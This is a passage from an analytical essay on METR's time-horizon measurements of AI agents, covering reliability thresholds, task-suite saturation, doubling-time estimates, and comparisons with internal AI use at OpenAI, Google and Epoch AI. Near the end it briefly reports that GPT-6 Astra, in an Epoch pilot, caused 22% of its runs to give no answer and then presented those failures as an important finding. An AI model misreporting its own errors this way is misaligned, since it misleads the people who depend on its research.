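| 80%, Ord's model | 19 minutes | 44 minutes |
| 99%, Ord's model | 51 seconds | 2 minutes |
| 99%, METR's curve | 38 seconds | 29 seconds |

Ord's half-life model is close for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but much too optimistic for GPT-5. He has since revised his view, concluding in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents become less likely to fail per minute as a task continues. They are therefore less reliable on short tasks than the model predicts, and more reliable on long ones.

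Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that success curves can't establish this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 15 minutes on half of its tasks and four hours on the other half. Its average success rate is 45% at one hour and 36% at two. A constant failure rate that gave 45% at one hour would give 20% at two. The failure rate is constant within every task but seems to fall with time, because most of the tasks the agent hasn't failed after the first hour are the easier ones.

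Repeated attempts at the same task help to distinguish between these explanations. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of cases, all of a model's attempts at a task had the same outcome. The expected figure would be about 60% if attempts were independent and success rates followed METR's curve. Zhao also used repeated attempts and found evidence against a falling failure rate for five leading models in METR's original data, under assumptions that cannot be verified from the data. In the enlarged suite, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times.

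A 50% time horizon is thus often closer to reliable success on half the tasks than to a 50% chance of success on each one. This weakens the reliability objection for users who can tell in advance which tasks an agent will manage, though other users must still check everything.

METR's main reply was that demanding more reliability does not change the speed of the trend, since 80% time horizons have doubled about as fast as 50% ones. GPT-5 also beat the previous record by about a quarter at both success rates. However, METR derives both time horizons from the same two-parameter curve, so the 80% trend does not independently confirm the 50% one. Moss (2026) argued in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that the 80% time horizons are wrong by about a factor of ten once one allows for differences in difficulty between tasks of equal length. Moss also found four growth curves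 that fit METR's data equally well but give very different forecasts.

There is no trend to compare at a 99% success rate. METR's curve implies that GPT-5 has a shorter 99% time horizon than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, even though GPT-5 is more capable, so the curve can't be trusted much this far from the 50% point. Faulty tasks are a particular problem at this level, according to METR's January note. If faulty tasks kept every model's score below 99%, METR would estimate all the 99% time horizons as zero.

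Another objection is that a fixed success rate is unfair to AI, because people fail at long tasks too. METR's human testers succeeded on only about half of the hour-long tasks. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* therefore measures the longest tasks on which AI is more reliable than those testers. This time horizon doubles every 1.9 months and would reach human level in roughly 2026 or 2027. But many testers failed because they lacked the relevant expertise or gave up, and METR's payments rewarded moving on from a difficult task, so their failure rate is a poor guide to how often an employee would fail at a familiar job.

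If performance at high success rates improves as fast as it does at 50%, requiring higher reliability mostly delays the outcome Bengio forecasts. The evidence favours this assumption at 80%, though that evidence is not independent, and nobody has measured the rate of improvement at 99%. METR added in its January note that doubling the time horizon does not mean twice as much automation. Even if an agent needs human help half as often, its remaining failures are likely to be more complicated and take longer to fix.

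## 2026: what newer measurements did to the trend

METR's measurements in 2026 showed the length of tasks AI could complete doubling faster than every seven months, the rate Bengio had extrapolated. The measurements also became less precise, because the best models could do most of METR's tasks. By November, the main uncertainty was how much of the growth on automatically scored software tasks carried over to other work.

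### A larger task suite and a faster rate

In January 2026, METR replaced its original task suite, TH1, with TH1.1. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because the old versions were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. The suite grew from 170 tasks to 228. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and used estimated times for the rest.

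The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but for models released since 2023 it fell from 165 days on the old task suite to 131 on the new one. METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty.

Much of the change came from lower figures for older models. The time horizon of the March 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes on TH1 to 3.5 on TH1.1. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, went from 289 minutes to 320. The number of doublings between the two models rises from 5.7 to 6.5, and GPT-4's lower figure accounts for four-fifths of the increase.

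Nguyen and Fithian found that among tasks of two to 30 minutes, longer ones were barely harder for AI. GPT-4's time horizon is also near the bottom of that range. A growth rate measured from 2023 therefore includes progress through the range, and may exaggerate how fast ability was growing.

Nguyen and Fithian's October 2026 paper does not dispute the exponential growth. They also estimated an ability score for each model. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's time horizons almost exactly, and more closely than the paper's own corrected time horizons did. METR's straight line may therefore track general ability at software tasks, with human time as only an approximate label for that ability.

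### Twelve hours in February

On 14 January, Cotra forecast the longest time horizon METR would measure by the end of 2026. The record was then about five hours, and the long-run trend implied a little under 20. She chose a median of 24 hours to allow for the recent acceleration, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

Five weeks later, METR published its result for Claude Opus 4.6, which it corrected in March to about 12 hours. One more doubling would reach Cotra's median forecast, and ten months of the year remained. In March she called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that agents' time horizons would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

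The result can also be used to check the seven-month rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6 came out a year apart, in February 2025 and February 2026. Each led METR's chart when METR first measured it, and METR has tested both on TH1.1. If time horizons doubled every seven months, they would grow by a factor of 2^(12/7), or about 3.3, in a year, and the leading horizon would have risen from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60 minutes to about 3.3 hours. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was 12 hours, which is 3.6 doublings in a year, or one every 3.3 months. Both models' horizons are above 30 minutes, so the easy stretch below that mark does not explain the difference.

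### How saturation affects the estimates

By February, TH1.1 was close to saturation, the point at which a test's hardest tasks no longer separate the best models. Cotra reported that Opus 4.6 had at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, and the suite has no task longer than 30 hours. When a model fails few long tasks, the estimate of its time horizon depends more on the shape of the curve METR fits and on its results on much shorter tasks.

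In its March note on modelling assumptions, METR altered Opus 4.6's record so that the model succeeded on every task under 15 minutes. Although this improved the record, it shortened the 50% time horizon from 12 hours to nine. Occasional failures on easy tasks flatten the whole fitted curve, and a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. The same change nearly doubled the 80% time horizon, to over two hours, so part of the gap between the two measures comes from the choice of curve.

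A few tasks can also change the result substantially. About 15% of the suite is public, and without those tasks Opus 4.6's time horizon falls to seven hours and 11 minutes. Most of the difference comes from the machine learning problems in RE-Bench. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one problem that Opus 4.5 had always failed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thought the high scores were probably legitimate.

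Errors in the task lengths matter most at the top of the range. METR calculated that 80% of its estimated lengths are within a factor of four of the true value. It is more likely to have overestimated the tasks with the longest listed times, so solving them inflates a model's time horizon. Correcting for this might cut Opus 4.6's time horizon by about 30%, though METR could not rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

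The table shows the check of the seven-month rate repeated with each adjustment. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stays at 60 minutes because METR found that older models were less sensitive to these choices.

| Version of the Opus 4.6 estimate | Time horizon | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| METR's estimate | 12.0 hours | 3.3 months |
| Corrected for errors in task lengths (about 30% lower) | 8.4 hours | 3.9 months |
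| Lowest of METR's alternative curves (35% lower) | 7.8 hours | 4.1 months |
| Private tasks only | 7.2 hours | 4.2 months |
| Bottom of the 95% confidence interval | 5.3 hours | 5.0 months |
| Prediction from the seven-month rate | 3.3 hours | 7.0 months |

No single adjustment restores the seven-month doubling time. The first three together would, but only if each applied in full on top of the others. The confidence intervals add a little more uncertainty. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's runs from 32 to 106 minutes, and if its true value were at the top of that range and Opus 4.6's were at the bottom of its own, the increase would be only threefold. However, both models attempted the same tasks, so an unusually easy or hard set would tend to push both estimates in the same direction. The year's growth was very probably faster than Bengio had assumed, although its exact speed is uncertain. This fits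 ErnestScribbler's finding that doubling times are more robust than individual time horizons.

On 8 May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on the current task suite. Adding longer tasks would raise that limit, but Nguyen and Fithian warned that the relationship between how long a task takes humans and how difficult it is might change beyond 30 hours. Each further doubling could then be much easier or much harder than the last.

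Cotra's more basic objection was that AI could reach human-level performance on long projects well before time horizons reach the two months implied by Bengio's forecast. An hour of debugging is hard to split up, but most projects that would take one person months can be divided, and teams usually finish them sooner that way. If AI agents can reliably do 80-hour tasks, they might be able to complete much larger projects by dividing the work among themselves.

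Cotra doubted that this would fully work, because people on a project benefit from understanding the whole project. She guessed that dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for workers without that understanding might itself be a two-month task. Dividing up the work is a form of planning, so her argument implies that planning is more important for long projects, even if most of the work consists of shorter tasks.

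### METR's November update

In METR's next major update, on 20 November, Kinniment and colleagues introduced TH2, a suite with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The doubling time across TH1.1 and TH2 was about 3.6 months. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays a report by the technology news outlet The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

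These figures fit the February result. At one doubling every 3.6 months, the task length would grow from 12 hours to 40, the top of the range Cotra gave in January, in a little over six months, by August 2026. It would reach 100 hours, her revised guess, around the start of 2027.

METR also tested work that depends on judgement, where the models did worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two of the tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI. METR's researchers scored these tests and considered none of them useful, though this doesn't show how close the best ones came. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

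Designing a useful test requires deciding what is worth measuring and anticipating what could go wrong. That is closer to what Bengio meant by planning than most of METR's software tasks are, so weak results here count against using the time horizon to measure planning. The results come from a single round of testing, so they do not show that judgement is improving slowly.

Some evidence suggests that the recent acceleration is specific to tasks whose success software can check. Epoch AI looked for acceleration in several measures of AI progress and found it in three, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, which suit reinforcement learning well. It found none on another test, WeirdML V2, but could easily have missed it because it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Epoch AI cautioned that progress may not have sped up in the same way on work whose results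 are harder to check.

### Time horizons inside OpenAI and Google

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, published the day after METR's update, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared the benchmark trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. OpenAI's data came from a post on how AI was accelerating its research, and Google's came from the model card, or technical summary, for Gemini 4 Argon. Naam put the benchmark time horizon of the best models on 1 September at 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's figure of about nine minutes, both of which are 80% time horizons.

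The 26.7-hour figure is a conversion from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), not a METR measurement. The ECI combines results from many tests into one score. That score is not in units of human time, so any conversion has to use models that have both an ECI score and a METR time horizon to relate the two, then extend that relationship to newer models. Here, the relationship is extended into the range where METR considers its own measurements unreliable.

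The 26.7 hours looks too high if it is an 80% time horizon, as a like-for-like comparison requires. Opus 4.6's 80% time horizon was a little over an hour in February. Doubling every 3.6 months would have brought it to about four hours by September. To reach 26.7 hours, it would have had to double every month and a half. Even four hours, though, is about 20 times OpenAI's internal figure.

OpenAI and Google were also not necessarily using the best model on the benchmark. When Naam compared each company's internal figure with the converted score of the same model, the converted score was 33 times higher for OpenAI and 41 times higher for Google. If the gap stayed at 33-fold, real work would trail the benchmark by about a year and a half, or roughly five doublings at 3.6 months each.

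Some of the remaining gap may come from whose working time is used to measure task length. METR's own maintainers were 5 to 18 times faster than its contractors. If OpenAI measures tasks by how long its own researchers take, and they are faster than METR's contractors by the same factor, the 33-fold gap would shrink to between twofold and sevenfold.

Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal time horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than benchmark extrapolations predict. Slower growth would weaken Bengio's forecast more than a fixed delay would. But even at METR's rate, the time horizon would double only slightly more than once in four months, and such a short period at one company is weak evidence of a different long-run trend.

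Naam lists three replies from critics, one of which is that ECI may not be the ideal measure. The implausibly fast growth needed to reach 26.7 hours supports this objection. But the objection weakens the exact ratios more than the conclusion that AI does worse on real work, because the internal figures do not depend on ECI.

Another reply is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies whose data Naam used. Newsroom America reports METR's finding that AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Outsiders therefore can't use it to work out how Anthropic's models perform on the company's own work.

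The last reply is that some of the tasks in the companies' data may be impossible, which could greatly reduce a time horizon measured at an 80% success rate. If 15% of the tasks cannot be done, perhaps because the AI has no access to a file it needs, the AI must succeed on 94% of the possible tasks to succeed on 80% of all tasks. On a curve like Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, this would reduce the measured 80% time horizon to a quarter of its true value. If more than 20% of tasks are impossible at every length, no AI can have an 80% time horizon. How much of the gap this explains depends on how common impossible tasks are in the data.

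### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI tested models on real work without converting their scores into lengths of time. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six leading models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. They graded the results by the standards they apply to employees. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back every piece of work if an employee had submitted it.

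The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. An agent that makes such mistakes may complete every step of a long research project and still reach a worthless conclusion.

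The test also leaves out some work that AI can already do. Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and the organisation now partly automates that step. This selection of tasks partly explains why there are no passing results.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that newer models had also failed to meet the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 percentage points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two had roughly equal ECI scores. This difference gives some support to the replies that ECI is a poor guide to real work and that Anthropic is ahead. Fable 5.1 had scored 65% in October, so if the two rounds are comparable, Fable 5.2 closed about half of the remaining gap to the employee standard.
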